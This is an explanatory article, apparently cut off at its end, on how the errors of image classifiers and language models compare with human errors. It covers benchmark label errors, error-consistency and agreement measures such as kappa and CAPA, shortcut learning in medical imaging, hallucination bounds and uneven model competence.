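# How the errors of machine learning models compare with human errors, and why fixing them causes new ones

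## What does it mean to compare a model's errors with a person's?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models label photographs, answer medical questions and write software, and all of them make mistakes. People usually judge a model by counting its mistakes. Researchers also study which photographs or questions it gets wrong, and whether a person would get the same ones wrong. People who check a model's work need to know this because, if they are used to human mistakes, they may look for errors in the wrong places. Developers have a related problem, because a change that removes one group of errors can introduce another.

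Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers and language models. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. A language model takes text and produces more text, which lets it answer questions, summarize documents or write code.

### Training, weights and accuracy

Both kinds are usually neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units that data passes through, with the strength of each connection called its weight. In an image model, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. The network processes an example, and the algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to bring the next output closer. After very many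 such steps, the weights hold what the model has learned. Because the same weights help to process many different inputs, an adjustment for one input can change the output for another.

Developers train a general-purpose language model in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months, uses a huge number of examples from across the internet, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will assist radiologists. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release to keep it up to date without repeating pre-training.

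To find out how well a model has learned, developers test it on examples kept out of the training data, called the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scoring, in which the model gets 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the average is its accuracy.

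An average score does not show which items a system got wrong. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the accuracy would have risen sharply without any change in the system.

Comparing two systems by accuracy loses the same information. Two systems that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may fail on the same ten questions or on ten different ones each. If they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, a person who uses one system to check the other will catch no errors. If they fail on different questions, their answers will differ wherever either one is wrong. Accuracy does not show a system's error pattern, meaning which inputs it gets wrong and in what way.

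Finding error patterns requires item-by-item results, which researchers seldom publish. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still describes item-by-item results as routinely discarded after the total is computed. The paper assembles more than 10.7 million responses to some 160,000 test items to show that a shared archive is feasible.

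### A set of claims to test

Schneier and Sanders (2025) express a widely held view in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They argue that AI mistakes differ from human mistakes more in their weirdness than in their number or severity. Existing safeguards developed around the mistakes people make. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. If models make different mistakes, these safeguards may miss them.

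For the contrast itself Schneier and Sanders offer examples rather than measurements. It breaks down into claims that an experiment could support or refute:

- People tend to err at the edge of what they know. Language models have no such edge, and might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.
- Human mistakes cluster, so one calculus mistake is a sign of more to come. AI mistakes do not gather around particular topics.
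- Human mistakes become more and less frequent with fatigue and distraction. AI mistakes come at seemingly random times.
- A person who gets calculus wrong will often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. A language model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.
- Life experience lets people guess when and where other people will slip. With models, by implication, the guess fails.

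To compare a model's errors with a person's, researchers can sort the model's results by topic and check whether the error rates differ by more than chance would produce. They can have people rate the difficulty of each question and see whether the model fails more often on the ones rated hard. They can also ask the model the same question twenty times, record its stated confidence in each answer, or ask people to predict its next mistake.

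The word "random" in Schneier and Sanders's essay can mean that errors are scattered across topics or that they come and go when someone repeats a question. A model that always failed on the same few odd questions would seem random to a user who came across one of them, even though its errors were repeatable. The difference affects one of the remedies Schneier and Sanders propose, which is to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This helps when the errors vary with the wording, but does little when the model makes the same error each time.

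Schneier and Sanders qualify the contrast between model and human errors. They note that small changes in wording can produce wildly different answers from a language model, but that the phrasing of an opinion poll also shifts people's answers. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, and people may do something similar. They also limit their argument to "the current crop" of models, meaning those of January 2025, so it may not hold for later ones.

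### When the reference answer is wrong

In practice, all these tests count an answer as an error when it doesn't match the reference answer. The scorer treats the reference answer as correct, but some reference answers are wrong.

ImageNet shows the problem well. Its standard test set has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes, and accuracy on it is the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the whole set from scratch. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, a species that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it; the team confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Another label, "computer mouse", is correct, but the photograph also shows a keyboard,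 a desk, a cellular telephone and several other objects on the list. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and a third of the images have more than one valid label.

Faulty labels can distort a comparison of errors. A person who answers "suspension bridge" for the bridge photograph is marked wrong. A classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels may have picked up their quirks and answer "pier", which is marked right. This counts as a human error and a machine success, when the reverse is true. If both answer "suspension bridge", they appear to share an error, although both are right. For the computer mouse photograph, if one answers "desk" and the other "keyboard", both are correct, but their answers count as two different mistakes.

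Such distortions affect some systems more than others. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that works with both text and images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, rose by 0.05 points. Part of any gain comes from the new scoring being more lenient, since it accepts any valid label, but the same rule applied to both models. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which depend less on labeled training data are more sensitive to the quality of the labels. People have never studied ImageNet's labels either, so the old scoring presumably understates their accuracy too.

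As systems improve, label mistakes also make up a growing share of their apparent errors. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a flawless system scores about 95%, and all of its apparent errors are label mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Among those on which human relabelers had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the test set as a whole. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake made by two models with 90% accuracy and judged about half of them to be correct answers. The problem extends beyond ImageNet. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets.

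Questions of judgment may have no single right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer items from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, their answers matched the reference answer 69.7% of the time. For one item, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", the reference answer was "unsupportive". Participants gave the remark an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, so a model that agrees with most people on this item is marked wrong.

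New labels help, but they don't settle every disagreement about the correct answer. Guo compared two independent relabelings of ImageNet and found that for 86% of images, they agreed on whether the original label was right. Volkov and colleagues also showed their annotators other models' predictions as optional hints, and acknowledge that the hints may have influenced some decisions, which would make those reference labels slightly favor the models.

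### Fair conditions

Even when the answer key is perfect, a person or a model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A base model can fail a similar test because it cannot reply in the required format, even when it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the other options. Experimenters comparing abilities have to keep such obstacles equal, or at least report them.

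Comparing a model's errors with a person's first requires giving both the same input. Image classifiers often receive only a central crop of each photograph. If the person sees the whole photograph, the two are doing different tasks, and the person may see an object near the edge that the crop removed.

Viewing time is harder to match, because it has no direct equivalent in a classifier that processes each image in one pass. The time limit set for people can determine whether they or the model appear to do better. *MentisOculi* (2026) compares people with the model Gemini 3 on visual puzzles, and simulates time limits by counting only the correct human answers that arrived before a cutoff. The model scores higher than people with five seconds and lower than people with ten.

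The answer format also matters. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two options but only 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes, and a list that long is hard for a person to remember. Volkov and colleagues therefore gave their annotators the ImageNet classes in small related groups. Someone who calls a sidewinder "a snake" may have seen the picture clearly but not know which classes are on the list.

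The comparison also depends on which people are tested. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on abstract visual puzzles, cautions that its averages describe internet workers paid at a given rate, and that other incentives, more time pressure or a broader sample might change them. A pedestrian detector doesn't tire over a long session or bring in outside knowledge, but people do both, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

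Unequal test conditions have produced apparent differences between people and models. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) revisited a reported gap between human and machine object recognition, and it disappeared when they made the experiment more equitable. The right conditions depend on the purpose of the comparison. Equal conditions suit the scientific question of whether two systems process the same input in similar ways. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model or a radiologist should instead compare them as they would actually work, with the radiologist's fatigue and outside knowledge included.

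### Three comparisons

Comparing a model with a person requires distinguishing two results, which Ying and colleagues call human-level and human-like. A human-level system matches people's accuracy, while a human-like system has a similar pattern of errors and uncertainty to people's but may be less accurate.

Comparing two models is easier to arrange than comparing a model with a person, since both models can receive the same file, wording and answer options. Researchers can use the same measure as for people, error consistency, which is how much two systems agree on what they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies. Wrong labels are still a problem, because the 66 classifiers in Guo's study all failed on the same 1,892 images, and most of those images were mislabeled.

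Comparing a model with its own earlier version keeps the test fixed and changes the model, often only its weights. The errors of most interest are negative flips, inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Here too, the answer key can be wrong. If an updated classifier changes its answer for the bridge photograph from "pier" to "suspension bridge", the change counts as a negative flip even though the new answer is correct.

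## How is the overlap between two sets of errors measured?

Every comparison of errors, whether between a person and a model or between two versions of one model, starts with a list of questions and a record of whether each of the two answered them correctly. Suppose a person and a model answer the same 1,000 questions and each get 800 right. The questions then fall into four groups, depending on which of them got each one right.

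| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 700 | 100 |
| **Person wrong** | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 200 wrong, and 100 of those questions are the same. Some overlap would occur even if their errors were independent. The model would then miss 20% of the 200 questions the person missed, just as it misses 20% of all questions, so they would share 40 errors. They actually share 100, which is 60 more than independence would produce.

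Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call this surplus the excess joint error and express it as a share of all questions: 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.06. They calculate it because it limits what a person and a model could gain by combining their answers. Imagine a perfect selector, a rule that always picks the correct answer when either of the two has it. It fails only on the 100 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 90%, ten points more than the person or the model alone. Nobody can build such a rule without already knowing the answers, but it marks the most that choosing between the two could achieve. For two systems with 80% accuracy, that limit depends entirely on how many errors they share:

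| Questions both get wrong | Perfect selector's accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.25 |
| 40 (independent errors) | 96% | 0 |
| 100 (the example) | 90% | 0.375 |
| 200 (same questions missed) | 80% | 1 |

### Error consistency

The last column is the standard measure of whether two systems fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to investigate whether image classifiers and people recognize objects in the same way. They first take the observed agreement, the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong. In the example this is (700 + 100) / 1,000 = 0.80. Next they work out the chance agreement, which is what independent systems with the same accuracies would reach: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

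error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the person and the model, that gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to the right-or-wrong marks instead of the answers. A value of 1 means that the marks match on every question, and 0 means that they match as often as chance would produce. A negative value means that the two systems share fewer errors than independent systems would. The lowest possible value depends on accuracy. Two systems with 80% accuracy that share no errors reach only −0.25, because they are still both right on 60% of the questions.

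Without the correction for chance, agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes and colors, calculates that two systems with 95% accuracy and independent errors agree on 90.5% of items. It also rewrites kappa as twice the covariance between the two sets of marks, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. In the earlier example, the covariance is the excess joint error of 0.06, so kappa is 2 × 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.375, as before. When a model is compared with a group of people, the covariance is between the model's marks and the share of people who got each item right, so error consistency is high when the model fails on the items that people find hard.

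High error consistency does not establish that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always return the same sorted list but reach it by different steps. They do treat an error consistency of zero as evidence of different strategies, but that inference is weaker when the answers are partly guesses. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people with one another on distorted photographs. Error consistency between people was much lower on images so degraded that they scored no better than chance.

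The value for a person and a model therefore needs a baseline, usually the consistency among people on the same items. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports that when ten people named objects from their black silhouettes, the values for pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, with an average of 0.489. A value of 0.375 between a person and a model on that task would be below the human average but well within the human range.

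### Unequal accuracy

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two systems have the same accuracy, kappa equals the probability that one system copies the other's result instead of producing its own. Suppose the model copies the person on 375 of the 1,000 questions and works independently on the other 625. On the copied questions, both are right on 300 and both are wrong on 75. On the other 625, both are right on 400, both are wrong on 25, and each is the only one right on 100. These counts add up to the numbers in the example. The copying is only a way to picture kappa, and a real model need not have seen the person's answers.

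This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. If the person stays at 80% but the model improves to 95%, and all 50 of the model's remaining errors are on questions the person also missed, the overlap is as large as it can be. Yet observed agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.77 and kappa is 0.35, which is lower than in the original example, where the model shared only half of its errors with the person. Kappa is low because the 150 questions that only the model gets right count as disagreement. A low kappa between a person and a much more accurate model may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy rather than a difference in which questions are hard for them.

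The copying probability also no longer has a single value. The same results would arise if the model copied the person on 25% of questions and was right on all the others, or if the person copied the model on 84% and was wrong on all the others. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. The factor is 1 when the system being copied is right exactly half the time. They therefore recommend comparing several models with people on a task where people get about half the items right, so that a model does not look less human merely because it is more accurate.

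Kappa carries no information when the model makes no errors. If the model answers everything correctly and the person scores 80%, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is zero. It is zero for any human accuracy below 100%, and at 100% it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A test that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore poorly suited to measuring error consistency, even if people still find it difficult.

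The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on two lists of ones and zeros, and it measures how strongly an error by one system predicts an error by the other. It equals the excess joint error divided by the square root of a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies. In the original example this is 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375, the same as kappa, because the two always coincide when accuracies are equal. With the model at 95% and all its errors shared, phi is 0.46 and kappa 0.35. Neither can reach 1 in this case, but unequal accuracy lowers phi less. Shi and colleagues use phi to compare pairs made up of a person and a model with pairs of models. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis because they considered it an unsuitable measure of agreement.

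### How many questions are enough?

All of these numbers are estimates from a limited set of questions, and another set of the same kind would give somewhat different numbers. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates kappa. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the kappa values form the confidence interval.

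In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. For the example, a standard approximation gives a similar interval, from about 0.26 to 0.49, with 400 questions in the same proportions, and one from about 0.30 to 0.45 with the full 1,000. These intervals are too wide to show with confidence that a second model with a kappa of 0.42 is more human-like than the first. Small samples also bias the estimate downward when accuracy is close to 100%, because one of the systems makes no errors in some of the random draws, and kappa is zero for those draws.

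Klein and colleagues advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 responses per system and to aim for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. Their advice to keep human accuracy at 50% has a different purpose, which is to make kappa easier to interpret when models differ in skill. An accuracy of about 75% is customary in perception experiments because it keeps participants motivated and leaves enough errors to compare. Many older studies used fewer responses and reported no uncertainty intervals. When Klein and colleagues reanalyzed well-known vision data, the gap between people and models held up, but many differences between individual models did not.

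### Different wrong answers

Error consistency counts the 100 questions that both systems get wrong as agreement, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, where one labels bears as cats and the other labels them as books. It compares this to a multiple-choice exam, in which two students who get the same question wrong may just have found it hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

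The simplest measure of this is the same-wrong-answer rate, which is the share of the questions both systems get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare language models. If the 1,000 questions have four options each, and the person and the model chose the same wrong option on 50 of the 100 questions they both got wrong, the rate is 0.50. Two systems that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. This chance rate falls as the number of options rises. Kim and colleagues calculate a chance rate of 0.127 for a test whose questions have three to ten options, mostly ten. A rate of 0.42 would be well above chance on that test but only slightly above it on a test with four options per question.

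The same-wrong-answer rate is calculated from far fewer questions than kappa. With 100 shared errors, the confidence interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. The rate is also more sensitive to errors in the answer key. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and both systems answered those questions correctly. The scorer records 20 shared errors with identical answers. Removing these questions lowers kappa only from 0.375 to 0.32, but it lowers the same-wrong-answer rate from 0.50 to 0.375 (30 out of 80), which is hardly above chance. A 2% error rate in the key is not unusual, since *Pervasive Label Errors* estimated a higher average.

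Systems also do not choose at random among the wrong options. A model may favor options in certain positions. If two models each chose the first wrong option in 60% of their errors and each of the other two in 20%, they would give the same wrong answer on 44% of the questions they both got wrong, even if they shared no misunderstanding. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) therefore tests agreement on wrong answers against a baseline that preserves how often each model picks each option.

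Another problem is that some wrong options are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how tempting they are on each question from the answers of all the other models in their study. They also use a different denominator, dividing the number of questions on which both systems give the same wrong answer by the number that at least one gets wrong. In the example this is 50 out of 300, or 0.17. If other systems that got these questions wrong gave matching answers half the time, independent errors would give about 0.06, and the rest of the 0.17 would be specific to this pair. Their measure combines how often two systems fail together with how often they then give the same answer, so it is useful for estimating how often a second system would fail to expose the first one's error.

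Image classifiers allow a further correction because the label "cat" means the same thing for every picture, unlike option B, which changes meaning with each question. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues define misclassification agreement as Cohen's kappa calculated on the labels themselves, using only the pictures that both systems got wrong. This corrects for the matches that two classifiers would produce just because both overuse "cat". Their second measure, class-level error similarity, compares how often each system mistakes bears for cats, trucks for cars and so on. The systems don't need to have seen the same pictures, so the measure can include older models for which only summary tables survive, but it cannot show whether the systems fail on the same pictures.

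### Agreement on answers, adjusted for chance

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a system gives. The same-wrong-answer rate ignores how often the errors coincide in the first place: it could be 0.50 for two systems with 100 shared errors or with four. To cover both, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa:

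CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, however, agreement means giving the same answer. To calculate the chance agreement, Goel and colleagues assume that independent systems spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options,

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

In the example, the person and the model give the same answer on the 700 questions both get right and on 50 of the 100 both get wrong, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.653, which gives a CAPA of 0.28. CAPA would be 0.42 if all 100 shared errors had matched and 0.13 if none had, while error consistency would be 0.375 in all three cases. With only two options per question, there is only one way to be wrong, so CAPA equals error consistency. Because CAPA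 assumes that errors spread evenly across the wrong options, it still counts agreement caused by tempting wrong options and position habits as similarity between the systems.

This simple version is for systems that give a single answer. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to all the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. The full version also replaces accuracy with the average probability assigned to the correct option. Goel and colleagues give the example of a question with two options, to which one model assigns 49% and 51% and the other assigns 51% and 49%. The models are nearly identical, but they disagree completely if only their top answers are compared. The full version gives them an observed agreement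 of 0.50.

A drawback of the full version is that it treats every answer as a random draw, so a low value can come from uncertainty as well as from differences between models. For example, if two copies of the same model always put 60% probability on the correct one of two options, observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, and CAPA is zero. People give answers rather than probabilities, so comparisons with people normally use the simple version.

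### The same questions hard for both?

A model may make far fewer errors than people and still be more likely to err on the questions that people more often get wrong. Kappa shows this poorly because it is sensitive to accuracy, so researchers compare question difficulty instead. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), which tests language models that imitate young readers, defines a question's difficulty as the share of readers who answer it correctly. It calculates this share for real and simulated readers, then correlates the two sets of values.

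The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each success rate with its rank from easiest to hardest. Suppose people's success rates on four questions are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and those of a group of models are 99%, 98%, 96% and 91%. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the models fail far less often than people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses ranks because they show whether one question is harder than another, regardless of how well each group does overall.

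This calculation needs a group of people and either a group of models or repeated attempts by one model, because a single right-or-wrong mark per question gives only two levels of difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* fits a Rasch model to many models' answers. This is a statistical method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. The resulting difficulty describes the whole group of models and may not match the difficulty for any particular one.

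The measure of human errors also varies. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses an expert's rating of each question as easy, medium or hard as one of its human measures. Experts can misjudge which questions people get wrong, so a weak correlation between model errors and these ratings does not by itself show that models and people fail on different questions.

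## Which inputs do models get wrong, and do they get them wrong every time?

The inputs a model gets wrong often have something in common, and experiments have traced several of the causes. If the errors were random, the model would get different inputs wrong from one test to the next, and a person checking its work wouldn't know where to look.

### Rare subgroups and shortcuts

A model can do well on average but poorly on a subgroup, like the face classifier that often misclassified women with darker skin. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described a medical case, a classifier that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without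 it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The classifier scored 0.87 overall. The team then split the X-rays with pneumothorax by whether they showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The score was 0.94 for X-rays with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the positive X-rays showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the easier cases. Patients without a drain have often not been treated yet, so the classifier did worst on the patients whom a correct answer would have helped most.

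The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. Training makes the model rely more on any feature that lowers its error, and a plastic tube is easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. The model's errors are then concentrated on inputs where the shortcut or the condition is present without the other.

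Some shortcuts are hard for a person to see. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and about 1% from the other. A neural network correctly identified an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the images by hospital system alone gives an AUROC of 0.86. A pneumonia classifier trained on the pooled images scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from a third.

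### Facts that appear once

For language models, the equivalent of a rare subgroup is a fact that the training text hardly mentions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents state it.

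No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a missing birthday from the others. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the errors of base models. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The share of these one-time facts, called the singleton rate, is 20%. A result that goes back to Alan Turing shows that the fraction of a sample seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A model that guesses a date for them will be right about once in 365 times.

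The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three terms from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training data each place on answers the model rates above a certain threshold.

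The bound is informative only when there is a lot of data. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 18% with 100 million examples. With one million examples the bound drops below 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative, so it doesn't exclude any error rate.

The bound also allows a model to make fewer errors if δ is large. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities, but developers can give up that calibration later. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still invent facts partly because of how people score them. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it.

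Models can also fail when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

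### Answers that are improbable as text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which affects its accuracy even on tasks where the likelihood of the text should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment from *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2024 study by McCoy and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

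According to McCoy and colleagues, the output reflects both the coded letters and the general probability of the text. The tendency toward familiar wording can correct a decoding error in an ordinary sentence, but in an odd sentence it replaces the right word with a more common one.

GPT-4's difficulty with the cipher did not come from the arithmetic. When *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gave the model an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, the model scored almost perfectly.

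*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and concluded that reasoning training can reduce this effect but might not remove it. Although o1 can work through a cipher letter by letter, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The effect also appeared when o1 reversed lists of words or decoded Pig Latin. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and o1 in 2024, so the effect may well be smaller in current models.

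### The gaps between known points

Training data contains few examples of untreated patients, obscure birthdays or odd sentences. Gans (2026) builds an economic theory around such gaps in training coverage in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. "Jagged" commonly describes performance that is excellent on one task and poor on a similar one.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered known points, the AI has the right answer. Between two known points it interpolates, which means that it draws a straight line from one answer to the other and reads off the value. The true answers wander randomly between the same two points, so the estimate is usually somewhat off:

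expected squared error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

The error is zero at each known point and largest in the middle of the gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error over the gap is a sixth of its length, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

To show how this affects users, Gans compares the AI to a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and long spans sag more than short ones. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters, so the average span is 5 meters. Someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If anything over 6 meters is unsafe, an engineer who relies on the 5-meter average will approve a bridge that is unsafe for the people crossing it. Statisticians call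 this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the known points lie completely at random, because the average task then falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, and the span under the walker now averages 3.4 meters. The long spans still take up 80% of the crossing. Gans infers that larger models will make smaller errors but remain just as uneven.

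That inference depends on where the new pylons go. Builders could put the same number of extra pylons into the long spans only. Each 8-meter span would become three spans of about 2.7 meters, and the average span the walker meets would be 2.5 meters, almost the same as the engineer's average. Developers do something similar when they collect training data for a known weakness, and Gans treats evening out the gaps as a separate kind of investment from scale.

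The theory includes no measurements of any AI system. It assumes that errors arise only from missing coverage, that the AI interpolates as well as possible, and that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. The bridge result relies heavily on the last assumption. People ask about Einstein more often than about obscure computer scientists, and training text also covers Einstein better. If tasks cluster around the known points in this way, users will see fewer errors than an average over evenly spread tasks suggests.

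Errors can also concentrate on certain inputs when no information is missing. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game with exact rules. Each board has a score that is low (12 or less), high (24 or more) or neutral (in between). This category and the earlier boards determine the odds for the next board's category. On average, the networks predicted these odds almost perfectly. The boards whose category they misread tended to have scores near one of the two cutoffs, although fewer than 4% of possible boards score within about a point of a cutoff.

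Tsiokos also searched for failures by constructing unusual sequences of boards. In the worst cases, the predicted odds were off by 0.25, the entire difference between the game's two sets of odds. Giving the networks the exact scores removed nearly all the misreadings when the scores came in a convenient format, but some wrong predictions remained. These networks are tiny, and large language models may behave differently.

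### Repeating the same task

Even on the kinds of input where errors concentrate, a model that fails once may not fail again. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Those answers can also all be wrong, as with the three wrong birthdays.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error repeats. They ran the same task at least 30 times, usually, and split the error into two parts:

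error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter, with both quantities added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A value of 1 means its average answer is right and all the error comes from variation among its answers.

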